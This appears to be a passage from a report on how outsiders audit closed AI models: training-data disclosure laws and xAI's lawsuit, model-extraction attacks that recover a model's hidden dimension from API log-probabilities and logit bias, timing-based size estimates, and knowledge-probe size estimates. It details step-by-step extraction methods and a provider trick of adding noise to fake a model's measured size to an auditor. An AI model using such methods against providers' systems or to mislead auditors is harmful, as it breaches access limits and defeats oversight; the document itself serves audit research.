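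The first disclosures were brief. OpenAI listed publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Orr notes that authors can't tell from this list whether OpenAI used their work. Even a fuller disclosure might not help them because, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

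Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* sets out the company's arguments that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, destroys its property by forcing it to disclose trade secrets, and is too vague to be constitutional. A federal court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

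Much depends on how strictly the appeal judges apply the First Amendment. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The lower court used an intermediate standard, under which the state must have a valid interest in the information. California argues for the most lenient standard, rational basis, and says consumers need accurate information to decide what to buy. A broad victory for xAI could also threaten the transparency rules in other states' AI laws, such as New York's RAISE Act. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November 2026 and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The judges had published no decision by 28 November.

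In the lawsuit, xAI claims more explicitly than any other developer here that facts about training data are valuable secrets. The suit is weak evidence of xAI's motives, because the company has to claim a trade secret to argue that California is destroying its property. xAI has also published summaries of the training data for Grok 4.5 and a voice model under the European law, and both summaries got middling grades. It seems a company can fill in such a form without revealing much, which weakens both the claim that these forms expose trade secrets and the hope that they will inform the public.

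### What a list of contents leaves out

Orr has a more basic objection to both laws. He argues that readers would learn little from even a complete account of a dataset's contents about why the developer included them or how anyone might contest the choice. People build datasets through a series of improvised decisions, and each affects the ones that follow. The documentation, written afterwards, presents the process as a tidy sequence, so readers can't see where the developer might have chosen differently.

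His best example is web crawling. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each run software that collects web pages for training. Outsiders don't know how these crawlers discover new pages or decide which to collect first, but research has found that such decisions can favour older, well-linked pages from English-language institutions. A developer could truthfully summarise its data as billions of pages from the public web without revealing this bias.

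Orr is right that a summary of contents isn't enough to hold a developer to account for its reasons. However, many people need only the contents. A novelist wants to know whether a company copied her book, and a researcher wants to know whether the training data was contaminated. The summaries published so far aren't detailed enough to answer these questions, so for now the lack of detail is a more immediate problem than the lack of reasons. Orr's objection applies at least as strongly to audits by query. An auditor may find signs that a model trained on a certain book, but can't learn from prompting the model why the developer decided to use it.

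### Did secrecy cause the turn to queries?

Researchers often explain black-box audits as a response to secrecy. Ellis and colleagues, for example, estimate hidden dimensions that most commercial providers keep private. Casper and colleagues offer some evidence that disclosure has declined more widely. They observe that most academic work on evaluating AI systems had used models whose parameters, data and methods were openly available, but some leading developers then began to keep most details private. As far as the public knew in early 2024, the audits those developers had voluntarily allowed relied on black-box access and limited background documents such as model cards, which summarise a model's properties. OpenAI's promise to give third parties more technical detail had not visibly changed this, though the company may have shared information privately.

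This evidence shows that secrecy towards the public and restrictions on auditors went together, but they are separate decisions. A developer could publish nothing and still let an auditor inspect the weights under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish a model's full design and let nobody outside access the weights. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-3. In 2020 a researcher could look up the model's depth and hidden dimension, but could study its behaviour only by sending it prompts through OpenAI's API. *Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2023), a review of the technology, reports that many writers called GPT-3 the ultimate black box, and attributes this to its size and intricacy.

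Auditors therefore rely on queries largely because developers distribute models through APIs, not only because developers are secretive. API access keeps the weights on the provider's machines, which rules out white-box methods for most outsiders. It also makes black-box audits practical, because anyone who can pay for an account can run thousands of queries without asking permission.

Some developers have also argued for this kind of audit. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google made it two years before the GPT-4 report, so at least one large developer was already promoting query-based audits to regulators when companies still published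 much more about their models.

The method is older than these models. For decades, researchers have studied discrimination by sending landlords or employers matched pairs of applicants who differ only in race, then comparing the responses. Sandvig, Hamilton, Karahalios and Langbort (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, adapted this approach to online platforms. They described five designs: obtaining the platform's code, questioning its users, sending it repeated automated requests, creating fake accounts, and recruiting volunteers as testers. They doubted that reading the code would usually work, because companies guard it closely and even someone who has it may not be able to predict what it will do with real data.

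*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is probably the best-known audit in this tradition. It tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services were given pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from six African and European countries, and had error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The test didn't require the companies' help. It would have been necessary even if they had published their training data, because a shortage of darker-skinned faces in the data might suggest a problem, but only a test can measure it.

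Developers' secrecy is the reason for some audits but not others. If developers still published everything they published in 2020, Ellis and colleagues could have looked up a hidden dimension in a table instead of estimating it. If developers went further and listed their training data in full, many attempts to work out what a model trained on would also be unnecessary. Outsiders have had to use queries for these audits because they only had access to the API. Wang and colleagues' comparison of chat products with APIs would be needed even without the secrecy. Publishing the design of GPT-5.4 would not tell customers how much worse or better its answers are in the chat product, so somebody would still have to send both versions the same questions.

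## Recovering a model's architecture from its probabilities and response times

Of a model's architectural details, outsiders have measured the hidden dimension most successfully. In March 2024 two research teams independently published ways to calculate it from the probabilities that commercial APIs returned, and OpenAI confirmed that one team's answers were exactly right. Providers then restricted their APIs. In July 2026 Ellis and colleagues published NightVision, a method designed to work despite these restrictions. It also estimates depth and parameter count from response times. All of this work relies on a mathematical limit on what a model can output.

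### Why outputs reveal the hidden dimension

In the formula z = Wh, the vector h has d numbers, where d is the hidden dimension. This is usually far fewer than the number of logits in z. The smallest of Meta's original LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, so 4,096 numbers determined all 32,000 logits.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of two. The table shows W, with one row for each token, and the logits for three prompts.

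| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, h = (2, 1) | Prompt B, h = (1, 3) | Prompt C, h = (3, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| ball | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| car | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| tree | (1, 2) | 4 | 7 | 1 |

For example, the logit of "ball" for prompt A is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. An auditor sees only the three columns of logits, not W or h, but can still tell that column C is twice column A minus column B. For "car", this gives 2 × 1 − (−2) = 4. The logits for a fourth prompt would also be a combination of columns A and B, because any h with two numbers is a combination of (2, 1) and (1, 3).

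This model's lists of five numbers vary in only two independent ways, although five are possible. The number of independent ways is the rank of the matrix of logits, which can't exceed the hidden dimension, d. With only a few prompts, the rank will equal the number of prompts, so the auditor adds prompts until the rank stops rising, normally at d.

In real models, rounding errors prevent any column from being an exact combination of the others. The auditor therefore computes the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each independent direction, from most to least. For the toy model, they are 10.37, 5.79 and 0. If a rounding error raised one logit by 0.01, the last value would be about 0.0025, still some 2,000 times smaller than the one before it. The hidden dimension is the number of singular values before the steep drop.

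APIs return log-probabilities rather than logits, but this makes little difference. Within each column, the two differ by a constant. This can raise the rank by at most one, and subtracting each column's average removes the constant.

### Measuring OpenAI's models in 2024

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried this on six open models and got within one of the published hidden dimension for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768. They then inspected the model's internal vectors and found that it used only 757 directions at its usual numerical precision. The method measures the dimensions a model uses, which may be slightly fewer than its designers gave it.

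No commercial API returned the full list of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the five most probable tokens, but it also let customers set a logit bias for a token. OpenAI describes this as a number between −100 and 100 that makes the model more or less likely to choose that token. The API adds the number to the token's logit before the softmax step. Companies use it to ban certain words or keep answers to a fixed format.

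*Language Model Inversion* (2023) had already used logit bias to recover hidden probabilities. Its method raises the bias on a token until that token becomes the most likely one. The bias required shows how far the token was behind the original top token. This takes several queries per token because the auditor has to search for the right value.

Carlini and colleagues found a method that takes fewer queries. They gave four tokens a bias large enough to push them into the top five, alongside the token that the model would normally have ranked first. Subtracting the bias shows how far each of the four tokens' logits is from that top token's logit. One query reveals four logits this way, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. To find the hidden dimension d, the auditor needs logits for only slightly more than d tokens.

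They also showed that a much stricter API would still leak the same information. Suppose an API returns the log-probability of the top token only, and customers can do nothing but lower a token's logit by 1. Call the top token's log-probability y_top without any bias and y'_top with a bias of −1 on some other token t. Let S be the sum of e^logit over the whole vocabulary, and p the probability of t. Then

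y_top = z_top − ln S.

Token t contributes pS to the sum. The bias divides this contribution by e, so the sum becomes S − pS + pS/e, or S(1 + (1/e − 1)p). The top token's own logit hasn't changed, so

y'_top = z_top − ln S − ln(1 + (1/e − 1)p).

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes both z_top and S:

y_top − y'_top = ln(1 + (1/e − 1)p),

p = (exp(y_top − y'_top) − 1) / (1/e − 1).

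In the earlier example, "The dog chased", the top token is "cat", with a log-probability of −0.4170. A bias of −1 on "car" raises the log-probability of "cat" to −0.3527. The formula gives (0.9377 − 1) / (0.3679 − 1) = 0.099, which is the probability of "car" in the original table, even though the auditor never saw "car" in an answer.

This trick can be imprecise because a rare token hardly affects the top token's log-probability, and rounding can hide the effect. It recovered logits to about 6 bits of precision, compared with 23 for the method that uses the top five tokens' log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues therefore used the top-five method on OpenAI's models, with the company's permission.

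| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the final layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five hidden dimensions. It let the researchers publish three of them because it had retired the corresponding models, but asked them not to publish the two for GPT-3.5.

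The last column of the table shows the cost of recovering W. For ada and babbage, the researchers recovered W almost exactly, apart from an unknown transformation. Queries can't reveal this transformation, because multiplying W by an invertible matrix and adjusting the earlier layers to cancel the effect leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because these include nonlinear steps that break the rank argument. They could tell whether a model applies LayerNorm or RMSNorm, two common normalisation methods, just before its final layer, because subtracting the average output lowers the rank by one only with LayerNorm. They found that ada and babbage use LayerNorm.

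Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), at the University of Southern California, arrived at nearly the same method at the same time. For *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. Identical queries sometimes gave slightly different answers, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware, so they had to work out which copy had produced each answer. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th.

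The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650 on the model's hidden dimension. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the actual value was 4,096, reasoning that developers usually choose powers of two and that faulty outputs can only make the rank look higher. About 500 faulty outputs would explain the difference. They also guessed that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, like most known models with that hidden dimension. The argument about faulty outputs is sound, but the one about powers of two is weaker, because babbage-002, for example, has a hidden dimension of 1,536. The guess of 4,096 is still plausible.

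### What providers restricted

Carlini and colleagues had a working attack by November 2023 and warned the affected companies in December. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the customary 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic didn't have to change anything because it had never offered logit bias.

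OpenAI kept the setting but changed it so that a bias still affected which token the model chose, but no longer altered the log-probabilities in the reply. A customer worked this out on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Logit_bias does not work now*. The change blocks both the top-five method and the −1 trick, which rely on seeing the bias in the reply. It doesn't block the older method of searching for the bias that makes the model choose a given token. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still describes that search as possible on OpenAI's API, though with more queries.

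OpenAI kept the list of most probable tokens at that point. According to another forum thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, the list's maximum length rose from 5 to 20 at around the same time. But a longer list helps little without a working bias, because repeating a prompt returns the same top 20 tokens each time, and finding the hidden dimension takes thousands of tokens.

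According to Ellis and colleagues, most commercial providers have since withdrawn both logit bias and the list of alternatives. Other evidence is more mixed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that only 164 of 710 endpoints tested on OpenRouter (23%) returned any log-probabilities. Of these, endpoints from Azure and Fireworks AI returned 5 per token, those from xAI returned 8, and the rest returned 20. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) reports that the documentation for OpenAI's and DeepSeek's APIs lists up to 20 log-probabilities. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that the Gemini API returned no log-probabilities, while Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, did. OpenAI's help page still described logit bias in July 2026.

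The tightest restrictions are on reasoning models, which write out hidden reasoning before they answer. Customers report in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that requests to several GPT-5 models fail with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 still returned some. Another customer's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows that customers generally can't set the temperature of reasoning models either, though they can for GPT-5.2 if they turn reasoning off. According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, customers can turn reasoning off for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship. If OpenAI applies the same rule to Astra as to earlier reasoning models, auditors get no log-probabilities from it and can't use any method in this section that depends on them, or many tests of whether a dataset was used in training.

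Where an API does return 20 log-probabilities, one query can still reveal the number format in which a model stores its logits, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. Each log-probability differs from its logit by the same constant, so the researchers searched for a constant that would turn all 20 back into numbers that a given format can represent. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a less precise 16-bit one.

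### How NightVision works

NightVision assumes an API that returns only the log-probability of the token the model sampled. The auditor can't use a logit bias to influence the sampling, so the only way to see a particular token's log-probability is to repeat the prompt until that token comes up. To find the rank, the auditor needs a complete table of log-probabilities for more than d tokens across more than d prompts, so every one of those tokens must come up at least once for each prompt. Ellis and colleagues call these tokens the common set.

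NightVision needs prompts that spread probability across many possible next tokens. With ordinary prompts, a few tokens take nearly all the probability, and in one example the 100 most probable tokens had 95% of it. Strings of unfamiliar characters work better because they give the model little basis for predicting what follows. NightVision tries random five-character strings from sources such as Arabic, Braille, emoji and mathematical symbols. It repeatedly changes one character of the best string and keeps the 20,000 strings for which the most probable next token has the lowest probability. With one good prompt, the top 100 tokens had 68% of the probability, and setting the temperature to 2 cut this to 14%.

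NightVision then sends each prompt up to a million times. The resulting table still has gaps, so the program repeatedly deletes the row or column with the highest share of missing entries until no gaps remain. This pruning reduces the number of repetitions needed. Without it, Ellis and colleagues' formula implies that, with a vocabulary of 100,000 equally probable tokens, an auditor would have to repeat each prompt about 870,000 times before 4,096 tokens had each appeared for all 20,000 prompts. Real tokens are far from equally probable, which raises the number.

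Finding the rank is also harder than it was in 2024. The log-probabilities contain rounding errors, and the singular values decline gradually, with no sharp drop. NightVision takes the arctangent of their squares, which are the eigenvalues of the table multiplied by its own transpose. This puts large eigenvalues close to π/2 and leaves small ones near zero, so the curve has a plateau followed by a descent. The program selects a range around the start of the descent, finds the point in it where the curve bends most sharply, and rounds up to a multiple of 128, because developers nearly always choose round numbers in binary.

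For OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the research institute AI2, the range was 3,585 to 4,730, and the sharpest bend was within a few places of the true hidden dimension, 4,096. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same hidden dimension, the range was only 1,655 to 3,077. Even at the maximum budget, the common set was too small, so the estimate was bound to be too low. An auditor of a closed model would have to recognise this failure from the shape of the curve, without knowing the right answer.

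### Depth and size from response times

The time before a model returns its first token depends on how much computation it takes to process the prompt. In each layer, the model compares every token in the prompt with the others, so for very long prompts, doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. Ellis and colleagues model the time as

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α,

where L is the depth, ℓ is the length of the prompt in tokens and d is the hidden dimension. They find the constants α and β by timing open models whose depth and hidden dimension are public. They then time the unknown model on prompts of several lengths, insert the estimate of d from the common set, and solve for L.

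For models built like Meta's Llama, the parameter count is P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld², where V is the vocabulary size. This formula uses default settings and omits a negligible term. For Llama-3.1-8B, with V = 128,256, d = 4,096 and L = 32, it gives 8.03 billion, which matches the published figure. The researchers took the default settings from that generation of Llama models, so the match is expected.

An error in d affects all three results. If the estimate of d is too low, the timing equation gives too many layers. The errors partly cancel in the parameter count, because the product of L and d stays the same, but the count is still too low.

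### Results on open models

The 32 test models have between 135 million and 30 billion parameters and hidden dimensions from 576 to 4,096. NightVision got the hidden dimension exactly right for four models and came within 10% for 12. The average error was 23% overall and 9% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For the hardest standard models, the error was between 49% and 64%. In a group of models with about 4 billion parameters or more, the average error was still around 40% at the full budget, so the 23% average is partly due to the smaller models, which are easier.

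When the hidden dimension was accurate, the estimates of depth and parameter count were within about 53% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters. For smaller models the error was often more than 100%, probably because comparisons between tokens don't take up most of their response time.

These errors are large for most purposes. A 23% error on a hidden dimension of 4,096 means an estimate of about 3,150 or 5,040. A 53% error on a model with 100 billion parameters means an estimate of 47 billion or 153 billion. Estimates this rough might be enough to tell a small model from a very large one, but not to show that a provider had replaced a model with one 20% smaller.

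### Could anyone use it on a commercial model?

Cost is the most obvious obstacle. For models with billions of parameters, NightVision needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $2 million at $10 per million tokens. The median budget in the tests was about 400 billion tokens ($4 million), and the maximum was about 800 billion ($8 million). In 2024, Carlini and colleagues paid at most $800 per model. Ellis and colleagues put NightVision's token use at 12 to 190 times that of the −1 trick, for a less accurate answer.

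Most of these tokens are input, which providers usually sell for less than output, and the estimate assumes no discount for repeating the same system prompt. A cheap model might therefore cost a tenth as much. But sending 20,000 prompts a million times each means 20 billion requests. At 1,000 requests a second, that would take more than seven months, and a provider would almost certainly notice.

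A flagship model would probably be harder to measure than any of the test models. The largest hidden dimension in the tests was 4,096, but GPT-3's was 12,288 in 2020. To measure a model that wide, an auditor would need a common set of more than 12,288 tokens, and NightVision often failed to collect enough tokens for a hidden dimension of 4,096.

Response times would also be less reliable. Ellis and colleagues ran each model on its own graphics processor, sent one request at a time, and averaged 100 measurements for each prompt length. A commercial provider handles many customers' requests at once on hardware it doesn't describe, and the internet adds delays. The researchers transferred their timing equation from one type of Nvidia processor to another with little loss of accuracy, but they had to time several models on the new processor to do so. The equation also needed a different β for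 the Qwen 3.5 models, which replace some of the usual comparisons between tokens with an operation that takes less computation. An auditor who doesn't know a closed model's architecture can't be sure which β to use.

Ellis and colleagues didn't test NightVision on any closed commercial model. Their experiments are good evidence that even one log-probability per token leaks information about a model's architecture, and a cheaper method may eventually exploit this. For now, an outsider who wants a rough estimate of a closed model's size would do better to test how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly.

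### Audit or attack?

In 2024, the two teams described almost the same calculation in very different terms. Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, called it stealing and wrote about an "adversary". They followed the conventions of computer security by warning the companies, waiting for them to change their APIs and deleting the data. Finlayson and colleagues called it a way to hold providers to account, and suggested that providers keep it possible as "a feature (rather than a bug)".

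They mainly argued that customers could detect changes to a model. All of a model's outputs lie within a space defined by its own W, and that space works as a signature. In a test on Pythia-70m, a small open model whose developers published many intermediate versions, an output from one version fitted only that version's signature, and not even those of the versions just before and after it. If a commercial model's outputs changed but its signature didn't, the provider had probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the signature changed as well, the provider had probably retrained the whole model. A customer could also catch a company secretly reselling an open model in breach of its licence, though the company could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly.

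Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers lose little if their model's hidden dimension is known, because it doesn't let a competitor copy the model or improve its own. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer, but were more worried that someone would extend the attack. OpenAI itself published GPT-3's hidden dimension in 2020, which suggests that disclosing the number isn't dangerous. A developer can still have commercial reasons to hide it, since it would help a competitor or a large customer estimate the model's running costs.

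Treating the calculation as an attack harmed outsiders. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that logit bias had legitimate uses, and the forum complaints came from customers whose software had stopped working as expected. Researchers also lost a cheap source of probabilities that they had used for other purposes. The team defended publishing on the grounds that malicious users were likely to find the same weakness anyway. Finlayson and colleagues found it independently, which supports this argument.

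A provider that knows about the method can also falsify the result. Carlini and colleagues suggested adding extra columns to W and feeding them random noise, too faint to affect the answers but strong enough to count towards the rank. They made GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, appear to have 1,024. A provider accused of substituting a smaller model could use this to make the replacement look as large as the original. An auditor can therefore trust a measured hidden dimension only if the provider has no reason to fake it or doesn't expect anyone to check.

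Asking the provider's permission can limit what auditors are able to publish. Carlini and colleagues could compare their GPT-3.5 results with the true values only because OpenAI cooperated. OpenAI asked them to keep the numbers secret, so the public learned that the method worked on GPT-3.5 but not what hidden dimension it found.

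## Estimating a model's size from the facts it knows

An outsider can estimate a closed model's parameter count by testing how many obscure facts it can recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) put 1,400 questions to 201 models and used the open-weight ones to estimate how scores rise with size. The method needs only text answers, so it also works on reasoning models that return no log-probabilities. It takes 1,400 requests, whereas NightVision would need billions.

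Bojie Li is chief scientist of Pine AI, a company that makes AI assistants. He first published the paper in April 2026 and revised it heavily that summer. His estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters in the first version to 4.7 trillion in the revision.

### Why a fact needs parameters

A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but it can't deduce that the town of Eliot, Maine, dates from 1810, so it has to store the date. If a founding year could be any of about 500 years, storing it takes at least log₂ 500, or about 9 bits.

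In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2025) trained models on controlled sets of facts and found that they could store at most 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter took up only 8 bits of memory. Other researchers have put the figure at about 3.6 bits, so Li works with a range of 2 to 4. Suppose a model has stored 10 billion facts of 9 bits each, or 90 billion bits in total. It must have at least 45 billion parameters if each stores 2 bits of knowledge, or 22.5 billion if each stores 4.

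This is only a minimum, because a model may have room for facts it never learned. Li doesn't calculate the bound for any real model, because nobody can count everything a model knows. Instead, he tests a model on a sample of facts and works out what size of open-weight model usually gets the same score. An estimate of a trillion parameters means the model recalls about as much as a typical open-weight model of that size. He now calls his results "effective knowledge capacity".

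### The questions

The questions fall into seven tiers of 200, from common knowledge to facts that hardly any model recalls. Li sorted them by putting each question to six "landmark" models of increasing ability and assigning it to the tier of the first model to answer correctly. The last two columns of the table show how a small open model and a large closed one scored.

| Tier | First landmark to answer | Example | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.5 |
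| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway | 97% | 100% |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 96% | 100% |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 51% | 99% |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 26% | 96% |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 3% | 95% |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 1% | 67% |
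| 7 | None | River that the Bolshaya Khopa flows into | 1% | 20% |

A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores. The tiers are rough. For example, the date of the Battle of Hastings is in the third tier, presumably because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got it wrong.

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. About 82% of those it produced fell in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty Li requested, because a model can't write a question about a fact it hasn't learned. For harder questions, he turned to databases. Another 557 questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 require a computer scientist's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. A model that gets only the field right earns half a point. He wrote most of the remaining 97 by hand.

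Li removed questions that a model could answer by applying a rule. He also left out researchers with very common names, and those in machine learning because AI training data contains so much about them. If a smaller landmark model answered a question correctly and a larger one didn't, he assumed the question was ambiguous and dropped it. For the revised version, he discarded another 89 questions with ambiguous names or wrong answers, leaving 1,311.

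### From a score to a size

For the 93 open-weight models in the revised calibration, the line of best fit is

score = 0.159 × log₁₀ N + 0.242,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li runs the formula backwards. GPT-5.5 scored 0.826, so log₁₀ N = (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 3.67, and N is about 4,700 billion. A single percentage point in the score changes the estimate by about 16%, so small decisions about scoring matter a lot.

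Size accounts for 91% of the variation in the open models' scores (R-squared of 0.910). The wide range of sizes makes a high R-squared easier to get, since the largest model has about 12,000 times as many parameters as the smallest and almost any test of knowledge could tell those two apart. To measure the error more directly, Li left out each model in turn, refitted the line to the other 92 and estimated the missing model's size. The estimate was within a factor of two of the true size for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%.

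He also calculated a range that should contain the true size 90% of the time. It extends by a factor of 3.2 above and below his estimate, which for GPT-5.5 means 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion parameters.

These figures make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Li excluded open models that refused far too often or whose recall had suffered in post-training. An auditor can see how often a closed model refuses, but can't easily tell whether post-training has damaged its recall. One open model with 671 billion parameters, a derivative of DeepSeek V3.1, scored so badly that its estimated size from the line is 8 billion.

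| Model | Score | Estimate (trillions) | 90% band (trillions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 | 1.5 to 15.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 | 1.1 to 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 | 0.94 to 9.6 |
| Grok-4 | 76.6% | 2.0 | 0.62 to 6.3 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.5% | 2.0 | 0.61 to 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 75.1% | 1.6 | 0.50 to 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.2% | 0.58 | 0.18 to 1.9 |
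| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.75 |

A size of 1.6 trillion parameters would fit every band in the table except the last, so an auditor can learn very little from the order of the first seven models. Li leaves Gemini 3.1 Pro out of his main list of estimates because its own correct answers define the sixth tier and inflate its score. The revision also predates GPT-6 Astra. Li had no developer's confirmation of his estimate for any closed model, whereas OpenAI confirmed the hidden dimensions that Carlini and colleagues measured.

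### Why the estimates moved

In the first version, each wrong answer subtracted a point. Suppose a small model gets 10 of a tier's 200 questions right, refuses 40 and guesses wrongly on 150. Its score is (10 − 150) / 200, or −70%. Li's code replaced negative scores like this with zero, although according to the paper it didn't.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found the mismatch when they reproduced the results for *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Small models guess more than large ones, so the floor at zero mostly raises small models' scores and flattens the line. On a flatter line, the same difference in score corresponds to a larger difference in size, which raises the size estimates for the highest-scoring models.

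They also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the questions about researchers. After they removed these questions and the floor, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with a range of 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

Sturb and LawrenceC didn't claim that 1.5 trillion was right. Removing the floor worsened the line's fit to the open models, reducing the R-squared from 0.917 to 0.815, and one reader objected to the correction for this reason. But the two corrections improved the estimates for some large models of known size. The estimate for Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, went from 3.1 trillion to 680 billion.

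Li replied that he had made the paper, code and website in about four days with AI agents and had published them without review. He reported that other reasonable choices gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He conceded that the method "currently [...] cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models."

In the revised paper, Li dropped the penalty, so no score can be negative and the floor no longer matters. But his no-penalty estimate for GPT-5.5 still changed, from 7.6 trillion parameters in his reply to 4.7 trillion in the revised paper. Removing the faulty questions explains little of the difference, since he found that it changed estimates for leading models by less than 5%.

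Having no penalty for wrong answers also favours models that guess. GPT-4.1 almost never refuses to answer, and its estimate falls from 2.2 trillion parameters without a penalty to 1.2 trillion when a wrong answer loses a point. Claude Opus 4.7 refuses often, and its estimate without reasoning rises from 538 billion to 1.2 trillion. GPT-4.1 is therefore estimated to be four times as large as Opus 4.7 under one scoring rule and about the same size under the other. The line fits the open models about equally well under both rules, so that fit can't be used to choose between them. Li chose no penalty because it leaves nothing to adjust, which is a good safeguard against tuning the answer but doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

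Newer open models recall no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size, and this important result did survive Sturb and LawrenceC's checks. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, scores at a given size rise by about 2 percentage points a month, so the test is a poor guide to size. On Li's questions the trend is 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is good evidence for his premise that developers can't compress obscure facts the way they can compress skills.

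### What else changes a score

Refusals can make a model look much too small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the calibration line, these scores correspond to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. In the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet only 15%, so the newer model's lower score probably reflects more frequent refusals rather than a twentyfold drop in size. Li treats his estimates for such models as lower bounds.

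The same weights can produce very different estimates depending on whether the model reasons before answering. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the line gives an estimate of 2.2 trillion with reasoning and 181 billion without it.

A model's score depends on its training data as well as its size. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but scores like a typical model with 1.5 trillion. If a model of its size can recall that much, most others must be well short of their capacity. Li found that models tend to recall facts that appear often in text. Among 78 questions with page-view data, traffic to the subject's English Wikipedia page had a correlation of 0.77 with how many models answered correctly. Models also do better on the founding years of journals, which bibliographies repeat constantly, than on those of towns.

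A developer could therefore raise a model's score without adding parameters, by including more reference works in the training data or repeating them more often. *Physics of Language Models* lists training duration among the factors that affect how much a model stores. But a reader of Sturb and LawrenceC's critique suggested that developers may stop paying to train on obscure facts, in which case the method would increasingly underestimate the size of new models.

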